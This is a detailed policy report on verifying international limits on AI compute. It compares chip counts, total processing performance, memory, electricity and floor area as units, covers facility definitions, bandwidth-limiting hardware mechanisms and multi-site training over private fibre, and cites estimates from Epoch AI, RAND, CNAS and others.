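Operators increasingly generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. SpaceXAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identifies plans for 177 gigawatts of gas generation dedicated to data centres. That is more than eight times the total power capacity, including cooling, of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, so many of the planned projects may well never be built. Those that go ahead will still depend on turbines and gas pipelines.

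The evidence on whether finance will limit growth is mixed. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Past that point, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on reserves to keep building at the same pace. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate barrier to growth.

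Local opposition is growing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their own area. It also cites Pew Research Center polling in which the share calling data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January 2026 to 54% in the summer. In New York, the Tonawanda Seneca, a Native American nation, and the environmental group Sierra Club are fighting a planned 500-megawatt site in court. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, the state has not decided whether its moratorium covers the project.

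Despite these obstacles, companies proposed new sites above 100 megawatts at the same record pace in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% to 64%, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Obstacles in one country may therefore affect where the next very large sites are built more than how large they are.

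## Should a limit count chips, computing rate, memory or electricity?

A limit of one gigawatt of IT power would rule out Amazon's New Carlisle site and allow Stargate Abilene, while a limit of one million H100-equivalents would do the reverse. Negotiators therefore have to choose a unit before a number. The candidates are the number of chips, their computing rate, their memory, the site's electricity and its floor area, along with network bandwidth, which describes the links between chips.

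### Number of chips

A limit on chips is the easiest to explain and needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and several sites can operate as a single data centre.

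A limit on the number of chips would allow very different amounts of computing, because chips differ so much. By the figures in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), one of Google's small TPU v5e chips has a fifth of the computing rate of an H100, and a GPU from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation has 2.27 times the H100's rate. A site with 10,000 chips could therefore have anything from 2,000 to 22,700 H100-equivalents.

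A limit that counts chips needs to define "chip". Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so a site could report the same rack as 36 chips or 72. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website covers chips designed mainly for AI and others that users can effectively repurpose for AI, but it leaves the precise definition to an annex.

A fixed limit on the number of chips also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, an operator who replaced every chip with a new one after five years would have about ten times the computing rate (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5) and still comply. Chip designers would also have a reason to put more processors into each package.

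### Computing rate

A limit on computing rate adjusts for these differences. The usual way to calculate the rate is to multiply the number of chips of each type by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. But peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and a chip may run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

American export controls deal with the problem through a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

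**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second. The formula includes the 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 does 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it does twice as many, but the bit length is halved, so its TPP is the same.

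| Precision | H100: trillion operations a second | H100: TPP | Blackwell GPU: trillion operations a second | Blackwell GPU: TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 15,840 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 15,840 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 4-bit | – | – | 9,000 | 36,000 |

The 8-bit and 4-bit figures for Blackwell assume that speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode.

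If a limit on computing rate doesn't adjust for numerical precision, the choice of precision can change a site's score fourfold. A ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would allow about 4,400 Blackwell GPUs if the rule counted 16-bit operations, 2,200 at 8 bits and 1,100 at 4 bits. A ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts for precision, would allow the same number in all three cases.

The H100-equivalent is nearly as stable. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website defines it by TPP, so its threshold of 16 H100s is 253,440 TPP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by 8-bit operations, because leading developers now widely use that format. Epoch AI notes that the choice seldom matters, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. But if a chip breaks that pattern, its TPP depends on the format. A treaty would then have to specify which format counts, and the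 obvious choice is the one that gives the highest TPP.

Numerical precision will probably cause fewer problems in future, because AI developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

American export regulations already require licence applicants to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a shipment, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. An early 2025 text of BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* capped some exports at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

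But the inputs are inexact. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that applies only when a chip can skip zeros in the data ("sparsity"). For Nvidia's chips, the advertised sparsity speed is double the normal speed, so a treaty has to exclude it, as the If Anyone Builds It definition does. Researchers also disagree about how fast some chips are. Rahman's figures give Huawei's Ascend 910C 0.61 times the rate of an H100, while Cottier and Bye use 0.76. The 105,000 chips they estimate at Horinger would count as 64,000 H100-equivalents at the lower ratio and 80,000 at the higher one.

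A peak rate also leaves out much of what makes a site useful. An operator can make a site more useful without raising its TPP by recovering faster from failures, writing better software, or choosing chips with more memory and faster links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index for inference that accounts for memory and links. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

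Inspectors have to calculate a site's peak computing rate from the models and number of its chips, because no instrument measures it directly. Identifying and counting the chips takes more access than reading an electricity meter.

### Memory

AI chips keep the model they are training or running in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked next to the processor. A site's total memory is the number of chips times the gigabytes on each. Memory capacity, unlike computing rate, limits how large a model a group of closely linked chips can hold.

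Chips differ widely in how much memory they have relative to their computing rate. By Rahman's figures, memory per H100-equivalent is 80 gigabytes for an H100, about 84 for a Blackwell rack, 35 for Google's TPU v6e and about 250 for Nvidia's older A100. One cluster can therefore have three times the memory of another with the same computing rate, and can train a much larger model. A rule based only on computing rate treats the two as equal, and Rahman finds that every reporting threshold for clusters so far has had this gap.

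Rahman proposes amending MIRI's draft agreement to cover any cluster with either more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulations, this would cut the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. (That works out at 14 bytes per parameter, because training stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameters themselves.) Developers could still divide a larger model among several clusters, but less efficiently. Rahman estimates that the amendment would raise the hardware cost of an unregistered run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly 50%. Such a run would also be easier to detect, though still possible.

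Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since workstations and standard eight-GPU servers would stay below the threshold. That is true of servers with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory. But eight Blackwell GPUs have 1,536 gigabytes and amount to 18 H100-equivalents, so a single current-generation server would exceed both limits.

The computing rate that a fixed memory limit would allow has changed unevenly across chip generations. It tripled from the A100 to the H100 but hardly changed from the H100 to Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that memory generally grows more slowly than speed. If that continues, a fixed memory limit will gradually allow more computing. Inspectors can calculate memory, like TPP, from the model and number of chips. They could also compare the totals with sales records, because three companies (Samsung,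 SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the memory.

### Electricity

Every large site already has electricity meters, and a limit in megawatts needs no list of chip models. But the limit has to specify whether it covers the whole facility or only its computing equipment, and whether it applies to capacity or average consumption. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity. A 100 MW limit on a facility's capacity would therefore leave 71 to 83 MW for computing equipment, while the same limit on average consumption would allow 89 to 139 MW.

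Electricity is also an imprecise measure of AI. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other scientific computing, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise false alarms. A power ceiling would therefore have to either exempt other kinds of supercomputer or restrict them too.

The larger weakness is drift. As chips become more efficient, a fixed amount of electricity supports more computing. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips puts the gain for leading chips at about 40% a year, which gives

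**1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4**

A 100 MW ceiling would allow about five times the computing rate after five years and ten times after nearly seven. Performance per chip is growing faster, at 1.6-fold a year, which would give a tenfold increase in five years, but part of that growth comes from chips that draw more power.

Even 40% may be a little high. The same overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year, or 3.6-fold over five years. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a similar gain of 33% a year, since the company's power capacity tripled annually while its computing rate grew about fourfold. A four- to fivefold gain over five years seems a fair summary.

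Computing per megawatt can rise much faster at an individual site that starts with old chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. If the projection is right, each megawatt will support 2.7 times as much computing after two years. Better cooling can also help operators. Under a limit on the whole facility's power, cutting the peak ratio of total power to computing power from 1.4 to 1.2 leaves 17% more power for computing.

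### Floor area

Floor area is the weakest of the five units. It can mean the area of the buildings that hold the computers or of the whole campus, which differ widely. Epoch AI traced the outlines of several sites in satellite images and found that the main buildings cover 0.36 of 3.5 square kilometres at Abilene and 0.07 of 0.39 at Colossus 1. On current capacity estimates, Colossus 1 has about 40% more computing per square metre of building than Abilene, and about two and a half times as much per square metre of land.

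An operator could fit more computing under an area limit by adding storeys or packing the racks more densely. KPMG's summary of the American chip controls of 2022 quotes a definition of a supercomputer that uses volume instead: 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (a room about 20 metres square and 3 metres high). The two speeds follow the same logic as TPP, since 100 × 64 equals 200 × 32. Because the definition includes a volume, the same machines could fall outside it if they stood further apart.

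### One site in every unit

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and the operator fills it first with H100s, then with Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, which implies about 700 watts per chip. A newer chip draws around 1,000 watts. From the specifications of a Blackwell rack, Epoch AI derives a factor of 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. If the same factor applies to H100s, the number of GPUs is

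**100,000,000 W ÷ (700 W × 1.74) ≈ 82,000 H100s**

**100,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 57,000 Blackwell GPUs**

| Measure | With H100s | With Blackwell GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 82,000 | 57,000 | −30% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | +59% |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | +59% |
| TPP | 1.30 billion | 2.07 billion | +59% |
| H100-equivalents | 82,000 | 131,000 | +59% |
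| High-bandwidth memory | 6.6 million GB | 11 million GB | +68% |
| IT power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| Whole facility, peak | 120–140 MW | 120–140 MW | 0 |
| Floor area of buildings | 2–4 hectares | 2–4 hectares | 0 |

The floor area estimate comes from scaling down Colossus 1 and Abilene in proportion to their power. These figures are rough but close to those of real sites. Abilene, for example, has about 124,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW.

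Whether the site grew depends on the unit. A ceiling of 60,000 chips would require the operator to install the faster generation, while a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow only the older one. The old American threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would cover the H100 site if operations were counted at 8-bit precision, but not at 16-bit.

### Two units and a schedule

| Fixed limit on | Computing rate it allows after five years | What inspectors need |
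|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 10 times | A count |
| Computing rate (TPP) | The same | A count and the chip models |
| Memory | Depends on the chips; probably somewhat more | A count and the chip models |
| Electricity | About 4 to 5 times | A meter |
| Floor area | Unclear | Building plans or images |

TPP is the best single unit for a ceiling on computing, because better hardware doesn't weaken it. Its main drawback is that inspectors have to know what is inside the building. At large sites, it works well in combination with electricity, since each covers a weakness of the other. If the operator of the 100 MW site replaced its H100s with Blackwell GPUs, the meter would show nothing unusual, but the TPP would rise by 59%. If the operator declared 41,000 H100s and the computing equipment could draw 100 MW, the declared chips would account for only half of the power, and inspectors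 would have reason to visit.

For very small clusters, memory is a better second measure than electricity. Sixteen H100s, with their servers and network, draw about 20 kilowatts, which is too little for an electricity threshold to be of much use.

Equal ceilings on both TPP and electricity would create a political problem, because Chinese sites need more power for the same computing. Negotiators could avoid much of this by setting the ceiling in TPP and using electricity only to decide which sites must register.

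The electricity threshold would still need regular revision. To keep pace with efficiency gains of 40% a year, a threshold of 100 MW would have to fall to 71 MW after one year and 19 MW after five. Recalculating it each year from the most efficient chips in wide use would work better than a fixed annual cut, because hardware improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that the computing a dollar buys barely rose between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. A threshold meant to register every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 122 MW if calculated from H100s and 77 MW if calculated from Blackwell GPUs.

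The TPP formula needs revision less often. New number formats have taken three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI, so reviewing the formula every three years would probably be enough. The TPP ceiling might have to come down sooner as algorithms improve.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the United States changed its export formula for computers because the old one gave inflated scores to machines that worked with short numbers. The new formula counted only 64-bit arithmetic, which suited the weapons and scientific computing of the time but would miss most of what an AI chip does today. An agreement that set numerical limits but no procedure for changing the formula could also be left with an outdated one. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act lets officials update its training threshold but includes no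 automatic formula, so each change requires a new decision.

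## What counts as one facility, and can network bandwidth be limited?

An agreement that limits computing capacity per site needs to define a site as well as the unit of capacity. Suppose a treaty allows 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, and an operator has 60,000 in each of two halls on one campus. The operator is 20,000 over the limit if the halls count as one site, but can add 80,000 more if they count as two. The same problem arises when one company owns two campuses 10 kilometres apart with a fibre cable between them, or when two unrelated companies each rent half of one building.

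### Four definitions

As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as one facility if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart. This suits a group that works from satellite images and permits, because outsiders can usually see buildings but not the cables between them.

President Biden's revoked reporting order combined location with cables: a single data centre, with links above 100 gigabits a second.

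MIRI's draft agreement has the broadest definition of a single cluster. It treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate servers exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work on a job together, however slow the links are.

The American export-control definition of a supercomputer, described earlier, is based on the computing rate within a fixed volume. In October 2023 BIS, the bureau that runs these controls, asked the public whether commercial data centres would increasingly meet this definition.

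| Definition | Two halls on one campus | Two campuses 10 km apart | Two tenants in one building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | One site | Borderline | One site if the building has one operator |
| US order of 2023 | Depends on what "a single data centre" means | Two | Two, unless fast links join them |
| MIRI's draft | One if the links total more than 25 Gbit/s | One if the links total more than 25 Gbit/s | One |
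| US supercomputer definition | Usually two | Two | Usually two |

The last column matters for clusters that share a building, such as SpaceXAI's in Atlanta. If the neighbours' chips count towards the limit, one tenant could unknowingly push another over it.

A distance rule is easy to check but has no technical basis. Light in fibre covers 11 kilometres in 55 microseconds, so a company that builds its second campus just beyond the limit loses almost no performance.

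MIRI's bandwidth test has the opposite problem, because it would count all of Microsoft's AI sites on the company's long-distance network as one cluster. The test's threshold is 25 gigabits a second, a thirty-second of what one modern GPU's network card can carry, and Microsoft's network has up to 16,000 times the threshold bandwidth. This does little harm in MIRI's scheme, which allows clusters of any size if inspectors monitor them. But if a treaty used the same test with a ceiling of 10,000 H100s, Microsoft would have to cut the links between its data centres or shrink its whole fleet to the size of one permitted site.

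A ceiling on facility size probably needs two tests. The first would use ownership and distance, which outsiders can check, to decide which buildings an operator has to declare together. The second would use bandwidth to decide whether distant sites also count as one facility, but it would have to count only links between AI chips that are fast enough to make a real difference to training.

### How long a synchronisation takes

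When groups of chips train separate copies of a model, the minimum time they need to exchange gradients is

**synchronisation time = bits exchanged ÷ bandwidth**

A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion gradients. At 16 bits each, they come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, they take

**1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds**

That is the time in one direction. Each group also has to receive the combined result, which takes another 160 seconds unless the link carries traffic both ways at once.

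| Bandwidth between two copies of the model | Time one way |
|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s (MIRI's test) | 11 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s (US order of 2023) | 160 seconds |
| 300 Gbit/s (US proposal of 2024) | 53 seconds |
| 800 Gbit/s (one GPU's network card) | 20 seconds |
| 800 Tbit/s (1,000 such cards at once) | 0.02 seconds |

The last row is the realistic one for a data centre, because developers spread each copy of a large model over many GPUs, and every GPU sends its share of the gradients through its own network card.

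In the Meta runs described earlier, the copies synchronise about every 20 seconds. At 800 terabits a second, exchanging data adds a thousandth to that time. At 100 gigabits a second, the exchange takes eight times as long as the calculation, so a 100-day run would take 800 days even if the two overlapped perfectly. A bandwidth limit relies on this slowdown, which makes large numbers of chips inefficient together without reducing the speed of any individual chip.

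### The fixed set

BIS sketched such a limit in its October 2023 rules. It asked for technical proposals that would let chips do small and medium-sized training but not train large models, and it suggested that it could exempt such chips from export controls. Its example works like this:

1. A manufacturer sells a set of devices together, with up to 256 accelerators and their ordinary processors and network cards.
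2. Each device keeps a private cryptographic key in a tamper-proof part of its silicon.
3. When two devices connect, each uses its key to sign a message, and the other checks the signature.
4. If both belong to the set, they communicate at full speed.
5. Data to or from anything outside the set has to pass through a channel limited to 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second in at least one direction.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) and named it "Fixed Set". As Ansari describes their version, a pod (a group of chips with fast links) contains only chips authorised in advance, and bandwidth to all other chips is low.

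*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the same mechanism "bandwidth bottlenecking". The aim is to let American companies sell advanced chips to buyers they only partly trust. Under the proposal, the exporter could update the limits remotely, so they would not be fixed for a whole generation of hardware.

A set of 256 H100s at 35% utilisation performs about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so it would need more than a century to complete the earlier example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is therefore severe if the boundary holds.

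The boundary would also partly follow existing hardware. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer design, explains that the fastest links have to be very short. Eight H100s share one circuit board, and short copper cables join the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. But Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, so a limit of 256 would rule it out. Together, those 384 chips compute as fast as 230 to 290 H100s, depending on the estimate, while the 256 Blackwell GPUs that the limit would allow compute as fast as about 580. A limit on the size of a set therefore needs to use computing rate as well as the number of chips.

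In the same rules, BIS (2023) dropped a threshold for chips' interconnect bandwidth that American controls had used for about a year to help decide whether exporters needed a licence. After public comments and a review of recent technology, BIS relied on measures of computing performance instead. The threshold applied to single chips rather than groups, so its removal is weak evidence about whether a fixed set would work, but it was the closest thing to a bandwidth limit that any government had enforced.

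### Limits in the building instead of the chip

Scher and Thiergart propose a version for chips that are already in use. Operators would arrange the chips in pods of 128. Links inside each pod would run at their normal high speed, but bandwidth between pods would be limited to 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment in person and with cameras, and might require a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals, but they would not need to see the operator's code, data or models.

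The figure of 1 megabit comes from a calculation based on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In normal training, each pod must send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, only text has to enter and leave the pod. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token and estimate a busy pod's traffic at 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

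They then consider a harder case, in which better methods could let pods synchronise 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold. That cuts the requirement to 13 megabytes a second, only about 150 times what inference needs. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would leave room for the text and still make training about 100 times slower. Splitting the model between pods by layers would not help much. In their example, that kind of training is about 2,000 times slower than Meta's was.

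At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take 75 days. The network equipment would therefore need a physical switch that restored full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The switch weakens the scheme somewhat, because a new model and a set of gradients can be the same size, and inspectors who cannot see the data would have trouble telling them apart.

A government that left the treaty could also restore full speed just by changing the network equipment. Limits inside the chip would be harder to undo, but operators can adjust external limits when training methods change. They may want some external limits anyway. CNAS notes that restricting the bandwidth out of machines that hold a valuable model makes the model harder to steal.

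### Encrypted groups

Later designs control which chips can read each other's data and need not slow any link. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design, usually called FlexHEG, that adds a small separate processor to each AI chip to check that the chip follows agreed rules. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the added processor. If someone opens it, the hardware either records the tampering or permanently disables the chip.

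*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such chips would form a cluster. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor (the small added one) reads this declaration and requests permission from an outside authority to contact the devices listed for it. The authority returns a certificate and the devices' public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the intended device can read. The guarantee processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it for each approved device and sends it. From then on, everything the chip sends out is encrypted with the session key, so an unapproved chip on the same cable would receive only unreadable data.

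The authority can therefore cap a cluster by approving only a limited number of devices, and it can add limits on bandwidth or time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a milder use, in which the encryption only proves how many accelerators an operator has connected. This would also help inspectors decide what counts as one facility, because they could define a site as a set of chips that hold each other's keys, wherever the buildings are.

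Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take only about 3% of its computing power, and special circuits might need less. But some network switches do calculations on the data that passes through them, so they would need guarantee processors too.

### How ready the designs are

In April 2026 Ansari rated networking limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and no such chips existed. Ansari rated FlexHEG one grade higher, as plausible but without working prototypes, and rated limits outside the chip, in the building's network, as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research.

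Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that external limits would take less than two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the hardware.

Chip-level designs will take longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres now under construction, but that looks very unlikely. They estimate that an integrated version would displace older chips at the leading edge of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it. If Nvidia began in January 2027, that would happen in late 2030 at the earliest and possibly not until late 2034. A separate component added to existing chips would be ready sooner but easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne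 also think a determined government could probably break into the best enclosures available today. CNAS agrees that current security features need much more protection against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware.

### Can a limit allow inference and prevent large training?

Sending text between pods takes far less bandwidth than sending gradients. But each pod must still be large and fast enough to run a leading model, which already makes it useful for training.

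Most leading models now use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks ("experts"), and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are usually on different chips. At each such layer, a chip has to send the token's intermediate results to the chips with the selected experts and receive their outputs.

Suppose a model has 60 of these layers and selects eight experts in each, and the intermediate result for one token is 7,000 numbers of 8 bits. The traffic is

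**7,000 bytes × 8 experts × 2 directions × 60 layers ≈ 6.7 megabytes for each token**

The token itself takes about 2 bytes. If the experts were in different pods, a link of 1 gigabyte per second could support about 150 tokens per second across all users, and a link of 1 megabit per second would take almost a minute per token. All the experts therefore have to be in one pod.

A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, which is plenty for a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that takes up one terabyte at 8 bits. Such models therefore don't defeat a bandwidth limit, but they rule out very small pods. Even the older Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision. A bandwidth limit can prevent the largest training runs and still be too loose for the strictest proposals. One Blackwell rack, with 72 GPUs and no outside links, can perform about 1.8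 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the rack would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI wants to prohibit in about seven months.

Images and video are another difficulty because they need much more bandwidth than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and monitoring the others more closely. They accept that a treaty might have to block some image and video services.

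Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because much of it is effectively inference. While the model attempts its tasks, only text leaves the pod. Chips need to exchange gradients only for the update that follows, which a much smaller group of chips could do. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if producing training material made up most of the cost of training, their limits would not prevent it.

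The pods would still need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. Sending a model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes about 17 minutes at BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte a second, and 93 days at the stricter figure of 1 megabit a second. BIS's limit would therefore hardly slow reinforcement learning, but the stricter limit would slow it unless the copies arrived while the switch was open. Inspectors could limit how often the switch opened, but the same rule would limit how often a company could update the model it offers to users.

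In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call the long-term usefulness of this kind of mechanism "increasingly questionable", even though they want governments to be able to pause AI training worldwide and it could help them do so. They give two reasons. Inspectors may not notice when an operator splits a large training run into many smaller tasks that each obey the limit. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got similar results.

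The trillion-parameter example shows how much such savings matter. The table gives the average transfer time for each training step, in one direction.

| Limit between groups | Ordinary training | 100 times less data | 10,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 GB/s (BIS's example) | 33 minutes | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 185 days | 44 hours | 27 minutes |

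If a step takes 20 seconds of calculation, a hundredfold saving makes the limit of 100 gigabits almost irrelevant. At 1 gigabyte a second, the transfer would take as long as the calculation, and the two could run at the same time. Al Ramiah and colleagues are therefore right about limits of this size, provided the methods work as well on the largest models as on the ones researchers have tried.

They are less clearly right about 1 megabit. Even with the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart consider likely, each step would take about 80 times as long as the calculation alone. That saving is a rough guess, made by multiplying results from separate experiments on much smaller models. Ansari finds no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing legitimate large-scale computing.

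Al Ramiah and colleagues would use bandwidth limits only alongside mechanisms that track or cap total computing over time, and the numbers support that. A very low limit could work for pods that serve only text, and would let inspectors rule out the largest conventional training runs there without looking at code. But it would not show whether the text was going to users or being used to train the next model.

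## Can one training run be split between sites joined by private fibre?

A company that owns several sites and the fibre between them can choose how much bandwidth to install for a shared training run. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, distinguish such organisational projects from community-driven ones, in which many independent parties pool their computers, often over links of less than 10 gigabits a second. Companies with private fibre have a much easier problem, and some already split training runs between their sites.

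### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

The most detailed public design is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). Epoch AI looked for American gas power plants that stand idle for most of the year. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most spare capacity, at almost 800 megawatts, and produces 2% of what it could. 23 such plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia could supply a total of 10 gigawatts. The design puts a data centre beside each plant and joins the data centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available, but uses them to show roughly where the grid has spare capacity.

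Ten gigawatts could power about 51,000 Nvidia racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. That is equivalent to about 9.3 million H100s, six times as many as Colossus 2 has. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would use data parallelism, so they would only have to exchange gradients.

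The sites exchange gradients once per batch, the amount of data they process between two updates of the model. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but above a certain size (the "critical batch size") extra data hardly improves each update. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research on smaller runs and puts this size at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

**2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million batches**

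**100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch**

Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add 5% to this, or about 250 milliseconds. The sites pass partial sums around the ring in both directions until each one has the total. Every link carries about 16 bits for each parameter, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). At 6 petabits a second, this takes 190 milliseconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres, and the switches add less than one millisecond. The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the 5% allowance, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The delay would be shorter if the sites sent some gradients while calculating others.

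The weakest assumption is the batch size, because nobody has trained a model on anything like 2,000 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's training used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds, and synchronisation would lengthen the run by about 80% unless it overlapped with the calculation. More fibre could shorten the transfer, but the 24-millisecond delay would remain and would by itself add 9% to the run.

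### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. Burying fibre along highways costs about $53,000 a kilometre, and the 120 pairs of fibres add $6,700 a kilometre, bringing the ring to $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at a little over $20,000 each, or $120 million across all the sites.

Epoch AI estimates that building the data centres would cost $90 billion, so the network would add about half of 1%. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied 7.7 gigawatts of IT capacity by $11.7 million per megawatt, the average in a cost guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which gives a range of $9.3 million to $15 million. Epoch AI's own ratio of total power to IT power, 1.35, implies 7.4 gigawatts of IT capacity instead, which would lower the estimate by about $3 billion. The $90 billion excludes the racks of chips, which would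 cost another $150 billion.

The network estimate has larger gaps. Long fibre routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometres, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). Epoch AI leaves amplifiers out of its total and suggests in a footnote that they would cost at most $4.8 million. With 120 fibre pairs and about 60 amplifier stations, that is less than $700 per pair at each station, which looks far too low.

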